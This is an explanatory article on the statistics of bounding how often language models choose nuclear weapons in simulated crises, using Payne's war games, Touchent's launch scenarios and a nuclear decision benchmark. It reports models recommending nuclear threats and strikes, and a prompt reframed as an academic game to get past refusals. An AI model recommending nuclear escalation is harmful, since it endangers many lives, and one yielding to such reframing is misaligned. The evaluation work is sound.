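# Bounding the rate of nuclear choices by language models when simulations show none or few

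## What the simulations count and why zero is not a rate

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write one piece of text at a time, picking each piece at random according to probabilities. For some years, researchers have placed these models in simulated international crises, as a government's leader or adviser, and counted how often they choose nuclear weapons. Defense and foreign ministries are adopting the models for analysis and planning. The researchers do not want chatbots to make launch decisions, and most nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of those decisions, but a model's recommendation may still shape the options that reach the people who decide. Oversight bodies and procurement officials therefore have reason to ask how often a given model would recommend a nuclear strike. Sometimes the count in a simulation is zero,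 but that does not show that the model would never recommend one.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest sample so far in which a model never chose nuclear weapons. The team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the AI company Scale AI, collected 29,580 answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to questions about how far a state should escalate a crisis. Each question offered five courses of action, the last of which was using nuclear weapons.

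The share of nuclear use in that record is 0%. The true rate is the probability that Claude picks nuclear use when next asked a question of this kind. It may be zero, or it may be one in a hundred thousand. At one in a hundred thousand, the record would most likely look the same, but a system that answered a million such questions would recommend nuclear use about ten times. Working out how high the rate could be requires a model of how likely each count is at a given rate.

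### The binomial model

A run is one execution of a prompt or simulation that ends in a recorded decision. The same model does not always make the same decision when given the same prompt. Jensen and colleagues asked eight models every question five times, and on average a model gave five identical answers to only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of them, the five answers mixed nuclear options (threats or use) with non-nuclear ones. *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), Scale AI's announcement of its benchmark, warns against judging a model by a single test run for this reason. A tester can hope to learn a rate, p, which is the probability that a trial ends in a nuclear choice. Here, "nuclear choice" means whichever event a study counts, and a trial is the unit that the statistics treat as one independent draw, such as one response or one side's play through a whole game.

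Suppose that p is the same in every trial and that no trial influences another. The chance that one trial passes without a nuclear choice is then 1 − p. The chance that two trials both do is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance that n trials all do is

(1 − p)^n.

The formula gives a model with a 5% rate of nuclear choices a 0.95^30, or about 21%, chance of making none in 30 trials. When that happens, the tester cannot use the count to distinguish this model from one that never makes such a choice. The chance of seeing none is 74% if the rate is 1% and 4% if it is 10%.

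Counts above zero follow from the same reasoning. Any particular sequence with x nuclear choices and n − x other decisions has probability p^x (1 − p)^(n − x). The number of such sequences is C(n, x) = n! / (x! (n − x)!), so the chance of exactly x nuclear choices in n trials is

C(n, x) p^x (1 − p)^(n − x).

This is the binomial distribution, which reduces to the first formula when x = 0. For 14 trials at a rate of 5%, the probability is 49% for no nuclear choices, 36% for exactly one, and 15% for two or more.

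Neither assumption holds perfectly in any of the studies. Assuming a single p for every trial is the less serious problem, because for a fixed set of prompts, differences between their rates can only make a count of zero less likely than the formula implies. A tester who reads p as the average over those prompts therefore errs on the side of caution. For example, if half of 30 trials have a rate of zero and the other half a rate of 10%, the average is 5% and the chance of seeing no nuclear choices is 0.9^15, or 20.6%, slightly below the 21.5% that a uniform 5% would give. Assuming independence is more dangerous, because responses to the same scenario (one described crisis, from which a team can make many prompts) resemble one another, so 29,580 of them carry less information about crises in general than 29,580 unrelated responses would.

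If we assume for now that the responses are independent, a true rate of one nuclear choice in a thousand would produce Claude's result, none in 29,580 responses, only about once in seven trillion attempts. At a rate of one in ten thousand, the same result would occur 5% of the time, so that rate is doubtful but still possible. At one in a hundred thousand, it would occur 74% of the time, so the result is almost no evidence against that rate. The confidence level a tester chooses determines the cutoff above which rates are ruled out.

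### What a confidence level promises

A sentence such as "the rate is below 10%, at 95% confidence" describes how reliable a procedure is. Suppose a tester runs 30 trials and declares the model's rate to be below 10% if none of them ends in a nuclear choice. If the model's rate is exactly 10%, the chance of seeing no nuclear choices, and so of making a false declaration, is 0.9^30, or 4.2%. This chance is smaller if the rate is higher, and the declaration is true if the rate is lower. The tester therefore makes a false declaration less than 5% of the time, whatever the model's rate. An upper bound at 95% confidence is the largest rate that the data do not rule out by this standard.

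After a model completes its trials without a nuclear choice, the probability that its rate lies below the 95% confidence bound need not be 95%. If a thousand models each have a rate of exactly 10%, about 42 will get through 30 trials without a nuclear choice, and the tester will wrongly declare that their rates lie below the bound. If the models instead have a rate of 0.1%, about 970 will get through, and a tester using the same rule at the same confidence level will be right about all of them. To calculate the probability that a particular model is dangerous given its clean record, the tester must first choose a prior, which specifies how common dangerous rates were among such models before the test.

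The percentage also covers only sampling error. It doesn't account for miscoded answers or for differences between the test scenarios and the situations in which someone will use the model. It also applies to each bound separately. A researcher who tests a hundred combinations of model and prompt and computes a 95% bound for each can expect up to five of those bounds to fall below the true rate, without knowing which ones.

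### How the studies produce their counts

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports some of the earliest counts. In each simulation, eight copies of one model governed eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each of five models was run ten times in each of three starting scenarios. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took no nuclear actions in their 30 simulations each. GPT-3.5 averaged between 0.7 and 1.2 per simulation, depending on the scenario, and GPT-4-Base, which lacked the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm, averaged about 20. For the two models with no nuclear actions, the results table lists the nuclear share as 0.00 ± 0.00%, with a 95% confidence interval. Common methods calculate the interval's width from how much the observations differ, so they give a width of zero whenever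 every observation is zero, even though ten simulations can't prove that the rate is zero.

The counts in this section come from three 2026 studies. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's move. Each then picked a public signal and an action, which did not have to match, without seeing the other side's choice. They chose actions from an escalation ladder, an idea Payne adapted from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn, with 30 options ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The models saw verbal descriptions of the options but no numbers.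 Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Payne also built in accidents. When a side chose an action at the level of nuclear signaling or higher, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three rungs higher.

Each of Payne's games has two sides, so the natural trial is the player-game, one side's play through one game. The 21 games contain 42 player-games, 14 for each model, so each model's percentages in Payne's results are fractions of 14. Claude crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 86% of its player-games, which is 12 of 14, and reached strategic nuclear war in none. Gemini reached it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident raised a lesser choice to the top of the ladder. Payne interprets Claude's zero as a learned ceiling that rules out total war. Claude's written reasoning,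 in which Payne finds the same ceiling, gives that interpretation some support, but the count adds little, because a model with a 10% chance of starting a strategic war in each player-game would still have a 23% chance of starting none in 14. Payne concedes that 21 games are too few for robust statistical confidence in all the findings.

Payne's models shaped the games they played, so no two decisions came from quite the same position. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, fixed everything except the last move. A model advises Alpha, which has nuclear weapons, against Beta, which has none. Touchent scripted nine rounds of rising pressure, and by the end of them Alpha has armed its arsenal. The model then picks one action for the tenth and final round, on a scale from 0 (pass) to 10 (nuclear launch). A launch wins at once, and Beta cannot retaliate. There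 are three scenarios: in the "desperate" one Alpha is losing badly and only a launch can win, in the "balanced" one the sides are level, and in the "dominant" one Alpha will win anyway. The prompt describes the contest as an academic game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when Touchent asked them outright about a nuclear strike.

Touchent wrote each scenario in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese to test whether the language of the prompt changes the decision. Nine models, three scenarios and four languages make 108 cells, with 30 runs in each, all from 1 March 2026. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs in each of its cells. Fourteen of the 108 cells contain no launches, and all 14 belong to Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, launched in 12 of 30 runs of the dominant scenario in English and in none of 30 in Japanese.

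The benchmark of Jensen and colleagues uses single questions instead of a game. Two specialists in international relations wrote 76 escalation scenarios with blanks for the countries. In one, an adversary's conventional strikes have destroyed half of the acting state's nuclear arsenal, and the options range from avoiding any action that might escalate the conflict to launching a nuclear first strike. The team filled the blanks with real countries, placing nine nuclear-armed states in the decision-maker's role, which produced 1,972 prompts. It then wrote each prompt in three versions, one plain, one with added sentences that describe a threat to the state's survival and mention a strategic nuclear strike, and one that mentions a tactical strike instead. This made 5,916 prompts, and running each five times gave 29,580 responses per model. The team randomized the order of the five options in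 each run so that a preference for, say, the first position would not look like a preference for restraint.

Claude gave a valid answer every time, so its count of zero has no gaps from refusals or garbled answers. The zero covers only nuclear use. Claude threatened nuclear force in almost 10% of responses, so the count depends on which acts are treated as nuclear. The highest rate of nuclear use among the eight models was 1.9%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The published rate for GPT-5.2 is "less than 0.01%". Multiplying a published rate by the number of responses doesn't reliably give a count, because Jensen and colleagues average over scenarios and weight each one equally. A single response in a scenario of average size would contribute about 0.003%, which suggests that GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use once or twice, but the paper gives no count. The weighting doesn't affect Claude's figure, because an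 average of zeros is zero however they are weighted.

### The counts

The table lists the zero and near-zero counts from the three studies. The last column gives the probability of a count that low or lower if a model's true rate is 5%. It is calculated from a binomial distribution, which assumes that trials are independent and have the same rate.

| Study | Model and condition | Trial | Nuclear choice counted | Count | Chance of a count this low at a 5% rate |
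|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Claude Sonnet 4, all games | Player-game | Strategic nuclear war | 0 of 14 | 49% |
| Payne | Gemini 3 Flash, all games | Player-game | Strategic nuclear war | 1 of 14 | 85% |
| Touchent | Claude Sonnet 4.6, dominant scenario, Japanese | Response | Launch | 0 of 30 | 21% |
| Touchent | Three Claude models, balanced and dominant scenarios, Japanese | Response | Launch | 5 of 180 | 11% |
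| Jensen and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, all escalation prompts | Response | Nuclear use | 0 of 29,580 | Practically nil |

Given these counts, Claude and Gemini could easily have the same rate of strategic war in Payne's games. If both had a rate of 5%, zero and one would be the two most likely results for either model. Payne may well be right that Claude respects a limit and Gemini does not, but the evidence has to come from what the models wrote, because one different outcome would be enough to erase the difference in the counts.

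Touchent's simulations produced no launches in 30 runs with the Japanese prompt, compared with 12 in 30 (40%) with the English one. This is good evidence that the Japanese prompt lowers the launch rate, since Touchent computes a probability of about 0.0001 for a gap that wide if language made no difference. But 30 runs are too few to show whether the Japanese rate is 5%, 1% or zero.

The 5 of 180 calls for more caution because it is a sum over six cells of 30 runs each. Touchent adds up the Japanese runs of three Claude models in two scenarios and compares the total with 52 launches in the matching English runs. All five Japanese launches came from one cell, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the balanced scenario, where the model launched in a sixth of its runs. The other five cells each had no launches in 30 runs. If the five launches had fallen at random among the 180 runs, the chance of all of them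 landing in the same cell would be about 1 in 1,700. The overall share of 2.8% is therefore an average over cells with unlike results.

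## Deciding what counts as a nuclear choice and as one trial

Every count in the table depends on what the researcher treats as a nuclear choice and as one trial. Changing either definition can turn a common event into a rare one, even if the model's behavior stays the same.

### Threats, tactical use and strategic war

In the benchmark of Jensen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate is 9.86% if nuclear threats count along with use, and 0.00% if only use counts. The definition also changes how the models rank. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks fifth of eight when threats and use count together, at 13.22%, but first on use alone, at 1.93%. GPT-5.2 has a higher combined rate than Gemini, 15.10%, but almost never chose use.

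Jensen and colleagues use the combined rate as their headline figure, and they warn that tools that so readily suggest nuclear threats could help normalize them. An official worried about a launch will want the rate of nuclear use alone. Sources disagree about whether a nuclear threat is more serious than conventional war. A standard dataset of historical conflicts between states ranks a nuclear threat below a conventional attack, while Kahn's escalation ladder places conventional war below nuclear threats. The team therefore doesn't claim that either is more escalatory, and its headline figure doesn't depend on the answer.

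Payne gives each option on the escalation ladder a value between −95 and 1000. The table shows how many of each model's 14 player-games reached each threshold, converted from Payne's percentages.

| Event | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signaling or higher (125+) | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Tactical use or higher (450+) | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Strategic threat or higher (850+) | 9 | 4 | 5 |
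| Strategic war (1000) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Strategic war that the model chose | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Reporting only that Claude never reached the top of the ladder omits 12 player-games in which it reached or exceeded the value assigned to a tactical nuclear strike.

Even these thresholds do not cleanly separate threats from use. Threatening to destroy major cities has a value of 850, well above the 450 for a tactical strike, so a side that jumps from conventional war to such a threat crosses the "tactical use" threshold without using a nuclear weapon. Claude justified one choice of 850 as "staying below actual nuclear use". A nuclear demonstration (an atmospheric test or a remote detonation) has a value of only 250 and counts as signaling. Some action reached 450 in 20 of the 21 games, and a few of those games may contain only threats, but HotHardware's *AI Used Nukes With Terrifying Frequency In Tactical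 War Games Study* reported that all 20 "saw at least one nuke fired". To count nuclear strikes, a researcher would have to count only the options that describe one (450, 575, 725 and 1000) and exclude the threats at 850 and 950.

Touchent avoids this problem by counting only the launch in round ten. The script arms Alpha's weapons, so the launch rate does not show whether a model would have armed them itself.

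### Chosen and accidental escalation

The last two rows of the table differ because Payne's simulation includes accidents. The chance of an accident was 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on whether the assessed risk of miscalculation was low, medium or high, and accidents occurred on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. In one of the two games where GPT-5.2 reached strategic war, it had chosen a final nuclear warning, one rung below the top. In the other it had chosen an expanded nuclear campaign, three rungs below, which is as far as an accident can move an action. GPT-5.2 therefore reached strategic war in 2 of 14 player-games but chose it in none. Several of Payne's footnotes wrongly describe GPT-5.2 as having chosen strategic war on those turns.

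Claude's zero is partly due to luck for the same reason. A strategic threat, at 850, is two rungs below strategic war, the top rung, so an accident of two or three rungs would have turned Claude's threat into strategic war. If Claude chose 850 once in each of the nine player-games where it reached that level, and accidents of one, two and three rungs are equally likely, then each choice had a 3% to 10% chance of ending in strategic war. The chance of at least one such war in the nine player-games was between 26% and 61%. With worse luck, Claude's row could have looked like GPT-5.2's even if Claude had made the same decisions.

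Counting choices is right for estimating what a model would recommend, and counting outcomes is right for estimating how often a crisis ends in catastrophe when a model is advising. The outcome rate also depends on accident probabilities that the simulation's designer made up. A log that stores both the chosen action and the final one allows either count. Payne separates choices from outcomes for strategic war but not for the tactical threshold, where an accident could have turned a threat against the opponent's forces, which is one rung lower, into a strike.

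### From turns to whole games

The choice of trial can matter as much as the choice of event. Some action reached 450, the tactical threshold, in 20 of Payne's 21 games, or 95%. Counted by player-game, the figure is 32 of 42, or 76%, because in several games only one side went that far. King's College London's summary of the study, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, can therefore describe crossing the threshold as less common than signaling, which occurred in 41 of 42 player-games. The rate per choice is much lower, between about 5% and 11%. The 329 turns contain 658 choices, two per turn. Payne lists 28 choices of 450 or higher that were followed by another turn, and final turns can add at most 42 more, so the total is at most 70. It must be at least 32, one for each player-game that crossed the threshold.

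A simple formula connects these rates. Let h be the probability that a model makes a nuclear choice on any one turn. If h is the same on every turn and the turns are independent, the chance of no nuclear choice in T turns is (1 − h)^T, just as it was for trials, and the chance of at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − h)^T.

At a rate of 1% per turn, a model has a 15% chance of making a nuclear choice in a game of 16 turns, about the average length in Payne's tournament, and a 33% chance in one that runs to the 40-turn limit. To go the other way, solve for h:

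h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T).

A tester who can accept a 10% rate per 16-turn player-game must therefore show that the rate per turn is below about 0.7%. The same conversion applies to single questions. Claude never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark, but that result does not quite rule out a rate of one in ten thousand responses, which would mean a 9.5% chance of at least one such recommendation in a thousand questions.

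The assumption of a constant h can fail badly. GPT-5.2 reached 450 in one of its six open-ended player-games and in all eight of those with a deadline, although open-ended games lasted almost twice as long on average (21.6 turns against 11.1). One in six over 21.6 turns implies a rate of about 0.8% per turn. At that rate, GPT-5.2 should have crossed the threshold in about 9% of its deadline games. If the rate changes from turn to turn, the formula becomes

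P = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_T),

where each h is the probability of a nuclear choice on that turn if there has been none before. This version holds even when turns influence one another, but a tester can't fill it in from the early turns alone. In one game with a 20-turn deadline, Payne describes GPT-5.2 as showing restraint for 18 turns before it chose multiple nuclear strikes on the 19th. A simulation that stopped a turn earlier would probably have added a zero to the count.

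The broadest zero result in Payne's study is at the opposite end of the ladder from nuclear use. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involve giving something up, which range from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender. Counting each action choice as one trial gives zero in about 650, with an upper bound of about 0.5% at 95% confidence. Counting each player-game as one trial gives zero in 42, with an upper bound of about 6.9%.

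The two bounds are consistent. A player-game contains between 15 and 16 choices on average, and a rate of 0.46% per choice (the unrounded bound) adds up to 6.9% over that many. If the choices are independent, counting turns instead of player-games only restates the same evidence for a smaller unit. It is a mistake to quote 0.5% as the bound on how likely a model is to make a concession at some point in a crisis. If a model that refuses to concede on one turn tends to refuse on the next, the 650 choices carry less information than 650 independent ones, which makes 6.9% the safer figure to start from. Both bounds also pool three models. For any one of them, the bound from its 14 player-games is 19%.

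The count of zero concessions also depends on a definition. The models chose "Return to Start Line" 45 times. This option sends all forces back to their positions before the crisis, and Payne classes it as the status quo. For a side that has advanced, though, it is hard to distinguish from a withdrawal, and a researcher who counted it as a withdrawal would report 45 concessions instead of none.

### Refusals and unreadable answers

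Sometimes a run produces no decision. Jensen and colleagues distinguish refusals, in which a model explicitly declines for safety or ethical reasons, from failures, in which it gives neither a valid answer nor a refusal, for instance because it runs out of space. They publish both counts but exclude these responses when calculating how often a model chose each option. For most models, the exclusion makes little difference to the results. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, had the most missing answers to escalation questions, with 4 refusals and 196 failures in 29,580 responses. Its published rate of nuclear use is 0.98%, which would rise to about 1.65% if every missing answer had been nuclear use, ignoring the weighting of scenarios. GPT-5.2 refused only once, but it chose nuclear use so rarely that a single missing answer could have changed its count substantially.

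Dropping missing answers changes the denominator, and with it the bound. If a model refuses 10 of 30 prompts and never chooses a launch in the other 20, the tester can report 0 of 30, for an upper bound of 9.5%, or 0 of 20, for 13.9%. Counting refusals as restraint makes sense if a refusal would be final in practice. It gives too low a bound if users would reword the question until they got an answer, because the relevant rate is then the rate among answers. A tester also cannot assume that the missing answers would have resembled the rest. In one of the benchmark's published failure examples, from a question about another state's nuclear program, DeepSeek-V3.2 answered with a nonexistent option in order to choose a diplomatic course that the list lacked.

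The options offered matter for the same reason. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses. Of the 40 alternatives the models proposed across all the benchmark's topics, only one had a nuclear element. Requiring models to choose from the list therefore moves a fair number of answers into categories they might not have picked freely.

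If a model refuses 30 times to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike, a table could record this as no launches in 30 runs or as no data. Touchent got around such refusals by presenting the choice as a move in a board game. This measures how often a model launches in a game, which may differ from how often it would recommend a strike to a user who got past its refusals another way.

Touchent gives no count of refusals or unreadable answers, and some of the results suggest that the number of usable answers varied. The launch rates for Gemini 3 Flash include 68%, 79% and 85%, and no whole number of launches out of 30 gives any of these. A rate of 0% is the same for any denominator, so a tester who reports zero should always report the number of valid answers too. Payne does not mention refusals or unreadable answers. A game of many turns needs a specific rule for them, since play cannot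 continue until each side has made a move.

### What to write down in advance

A tester can settle all of this in a few sentences before the first run. For a game like Payne's, they might read: "A model makes a nuclear choice if, before any accident, it selects an option in which a nuclear weapon strikes the opponent. A trial is one player-game with a 15-turn deadline. If a model refuses to move, we will stop the game, record it as missing, and report the rate both without the missing games and with all of them counted as nuclear choices." The plan should also name the scenarios the tester will pool and the number of runs, so nobody can stop early because the count looks good.

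If there is no such plan, a reader can look for signs that someone chose the definition after seeing the results. One sign is a cutoff just above the most severe action the model took. Claude never went beyond 850 in Payne's games, so raising the cutoff by one rung, from 850 to 950, changes the count from 9 of 14 to 0 of 14. Payne reports several cutoffs side by side, so readers can see this effect.

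A total can also mislead by leaving out inconvenient conditions. Touchent's count of 5 launches in 180 Japanese runs (2.8%) covers only the balanced and dominant scenarios. In the desperate scenario, the same three Claude models launched 40 times in 90 runs, and including those runs raises the total to 45 of 270, or 17%. Launching is the only way to win the desperate scenario, which is a good reason to count it separately, but that reason is more convincing if researchers give it before they see the results.

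A category built from examples in the data can also mislead. Touchent tested whether moral language goes with restraint, using a list of moral words compiled after reading the models' reasoning, and calls the test exploratory. In English runs of the dominant scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 1 of the 13 runs whose reasoning contained such words and in 11 of the 17 others. Touchent calculates that a gap this wide would have a probability of 0.002 if the words and the decision were unrelated. That calculation assumes the list was fixed in advance, so the result needs to be confirmed on new runs scored with the same list.

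## Computing the interval from zero or a few nuclear choices

A tester who has defined what counts as an event and a trial can compute the interval from the number of nuclear choices, x, and the number of trials, n. If x is zero, the upper bound follows from one line of algebra, but if x is one or more, the result also depends on the choice of method. All the methods assume that trials are independent, so their bounds are often too low for real simulations.

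### The exact bound for a count of zero

A model with rate p gets through n trials without a nuclear choice with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability has fallen to exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking the nth root of both sides and rearranging gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Claude never reached strategic war in its 14 player-games in Payne's tournament, so the upper bound on its rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/14), or 19.3%. A model that reaches strategic war in nearly one game out of five could also show none in 14 games. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never launched in the 30 Japanese runs of Touchent's dominant scenario, which gives a bound of 9.5%.

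The other two Claude models in Touchent's Japanese total never launched in the balanced or dominant scenario, so their count is 0 of 120 and the bound on their average rate is 2.5%. This bound is a little too low, because the one model that launched was excluded after its result was known. For Claude Sonnet 4.5's 29,580 answers in the benchmark of Jensen and colleagues, the formula gives a bound of 0.0101%, or about one in 9,900.

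### The rule of three

Few people can take a 14th root in their heads. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 leads to a shortcut:

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 2.996, and

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. The 3 belongs to the 95% level. At 99% it becomes 4.6, because ln 0.01 is −4.605.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought the rule to doctors in a 1983 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, also credit Louis, who published on the problem in 1981. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. No series had reported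 a major blood-vessel injury that cost a patient a limb or their life, and some surgeons were already recommending the technique as the method of choice. Depending on the series, the risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. The higher figure corresponds to a series of about 25 patients, slightly fewer than the number of runs in one of Touchent's cells.

The rule always overstates the exact bound slightly, because −ln(1 − p) is a little larger than p. For 14 trials it gives 21.4% instead of 19.3%, and for 30 trials 10% instead of 9.5%. At 120 trials, both round to 2.5%. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the rule for more than 30 trials, though at 20 the error is only about one percentage point. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* (Browne, 2002) gives a better version for small samples, 3/(n + 1.7), found by a simple search.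 It understates the exact bound by less than 1% of that bound whenever n is above 3. For Claude's 14 player-games it gives 19.1%.

The 3 limits the expected number of events in the next n trials, but the actual number can be higher. People sometimes read the 3 as a limit on the actual number, a mistake that Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) point out in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*. Suppose a tester runs a second batch as large as the first, at the same rate. If the two batches together contain four nuclear choices, each is equally likely to fall in either batch, so all four fall in the second with probability (1/2)^4, or 6.25%. A tester who sees none in the first batch can therefore predict at most three in the second with only 93.75% confidence, and fewer than three with 87.5%. Tuyl and colleagues suggest a rule of four for this purpose, and by the same reasoning "at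 most four" has about 97% confidence. Four recommendations of nuclear use in Claude's next 29,580 answers to the benchmark would therefore be little reason to think that the model had changed.

### One-sided and two-sided bounds

Many calculators return a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The upper limit then solves (1 − p)^n = 0.025. Since ln 0.025 is −3.689, the shortcut becomes about 3.7/n. The upper limit is 23.2% for Claude's 0 of 14, 11.6% for 0 of 30, and 3.0% for 0 of 120. Two people can therefore correctly publish different "95%" limits for the same record of zero nuclear choices.

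The lower end of the interval is zero when the count is zero, so the 2.5% reserved for that end seems wasted. It is tempting to move it to the upper end and report 3/n. A tester may do this only if the plan called for a one-sided bound before the runs began. StatPages' *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals*, an online calculator, treated zero counts in this special way from 2004 until 2007, when its creator reversed the change. For some true rates, the intervals no longer had 95% coverage. (Coverage is how often a method's interval contains the true rate over many repetitions of a study.)

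Suppose a test has 14 trials and the true rate is just above 19.3%. About 5% of such tests will record no nuclear choices, and the one-sided bound will then lie just below the true rate. About 1% will record seven or more, and the two-sided interval will then start above the true rate. The combined error rate is 5.9%, more than the 5% the tester stated. Someone who only wants to know how high the rate could be should choose the one-sided bound in advance and keep it whatever the count.

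### Why the textbook interval collapses

Introductory courses teach a simpler interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

where p̂ = x/n is the observed share. Statisticians call it the Wald interval. If x is zero, p̂ is zero, the square root is zero, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Rivera and colleagues' "0.00 ± 0.00%" for GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 shows a similar collapse.

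The formula requires the variation in the count at the true rate, but it substitutes the observed rate. When the observed rate is zero, this means assuming that the model can never make a nuclear choice, which is what the tester wants to find out. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), an article in the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, notes that the common approximate methods do not work when a study records no adverse events, and that studies often leave out the interval then.

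With one event, the textbook formula produces an interval, but a poor one. Gemini chose strategic war in 1 of 14 player-games, for which the formula gives −6.3% to 20.6%. The lower end is impossible because a rate can't be negative. The upper end is more misleading because it looks reasonable but is more than ten percentage points below what better methods give.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, studied how badly this interval performs. For any fixed number of trials, its coverage falls to zero as the true rate approaches zero. With 14 trials and a true rate of 1%, for example, 87% of tests will record no nuclear choices and produce an interval containing only zero, so the interval will contain the true rate at most 13% of the time.

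A larger sample does not guarantee better coverage either. At a true rate of 0.5%, Brown and colleagues calculate a coverage of 94.5% for 591 trials and 79.2% for 592. The drop comes from tests that record exactly one event, which are about 15% of tests at this rate. With 591 trials, their interval ends just above 0.5% and includes the true rate, but with 592 it ends just below 0.5% and excludes it.

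To prevent such failures, several of the 11 textbooks that Brown and colleagues surveyed allow the interval only if np and n(1 − p) are at least 5 or 10. A tester can't check this condition because p is unknown, and the coverage can be too low even when it holds. For nuclear choices, the condition would also exclude most of the interesting cases. If a model's rate were one in ten thousand, a tester would need at least 50,000 trials to meet it.

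### The Clopper-Pearson interval

In 1934, Clopper and Pearson extended the reasoning behind the exact bound to any count. Their interval contains every rate that passes two binomial tests, which check whether the observed count is surprisingly low or surprisingly high for that rate.

For Gemini's 1 of 14, the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval is the rate at which the chance of a count of 0 or 1 is 2.5%. That chance is 19.8% at a rate of 20%, 4.7% at 30% and 0.8% at 40%, and it reaches 2.5% at 33.9%. The lower end is the rate at which the chance of a count of 1 or more is 2.5%. That chance is 1 − (1 − p)^14, where p is the rate, and it equals 2.5% when p is 0.18%. The interval therefore runs from about 0.2% to 33.9%.

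In general, if X is the count that a new set of n trials would produce, the lower end solves P(X ≥ x) = 0.025 and the upper end solves P(X ≤ x) = 0.025. For most counts these equations have no neat algebraic solution, but the beta distribution, a family of probability distributions on the range from 0 to 1, gives the answers directly:

lower end = B(0.025; x, n − x + 1)

upper end = B(0.975; x + 1, n − x).

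Here B(q; a, b) is the value below which a beta distribution with parameters a and b has probability q. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.975, 2, 13) returns 0.339, the upper end of Gemini's interval. When x is 0, the lower end is 0, and when x equals n, the upper end is 1. Replacing 0.975 with 0.95 gives a one-sided 95% upper bound, which for Gemini is 0.297. When x is 0, this bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The rule of three therefore approximates the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound. Tuyl and colleagues show that no other popular method based on coverage leads to the rule. Some Bayesian methods do, with a suitable prior.

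For long tests with few events, the same bound is approximately 3.0/n for no events, 4.7/n for one, 6.3/n for two and 7.8/n for three. A single nuclear choice therefore raises the bound by a little over half. GPT-5.2 seems to have chosen nuclear use once or twice in the benchmark's 29,580 responses, which would put its bound at about one in 6,200 or one in 4,700. Claude made no such choices, and its bound is one in 9,900, roughly half to two-thirds of GPT-5.2's.

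### The Wilson interval

Wilson (1927), in *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference*, took another route. Wilson's interval keeps the bell-curve approximation behind the textbook formula but corrects its central mistake. For each candidate rate p, it uses the standard error that would apply if p were the true rate. A candidate stays in the interval if

|p̂ − p| ≤ z √(p(1 − p)/n),

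where z is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval and 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

[x + z²/2 ± z √n √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n))] / (n + z²).

For 1 of 14, the center is (1 + 1.92)/(14 + 3.84), or 16.4%. The margin on either side is 15.1 percentage points, so the interval runs from 1.3% to 31.5%. The center is more than twice the observed 7.1% because the formula pulls small shares toward one half, though less strongly as n grows.

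For a count of zero, p̂ disappears and the condition becomes p² ≤ z² p(1 − p)/n. Dividing by p and rearranging gives an upper end of

z²/(n + z²).

For Claude's 0 of 14, the two-sided version gives an upper bound of 3.84/17.84, or 21.5%. In the one-sided version, z² is 2.71 and the bound is 16.2%. The table compares the methods for the three zero counts.

| Method | Approximate upper end for large n | 0 of 14 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 120 |
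|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wilson, one-sided | 2.7/n | 16.2% | 8.3% | 2.2% |
| Clopper-Pearson, one-sided | 3.0/n | 19.3% | 9.5% | 2.5% |
| Clopper-Pearson, two-sided | 3.7/n | 23.2% | 11.6% | 3.0% |
| Wilson, two-sided | 3.8/n | 21.5% | 11.4% | 3.1% |

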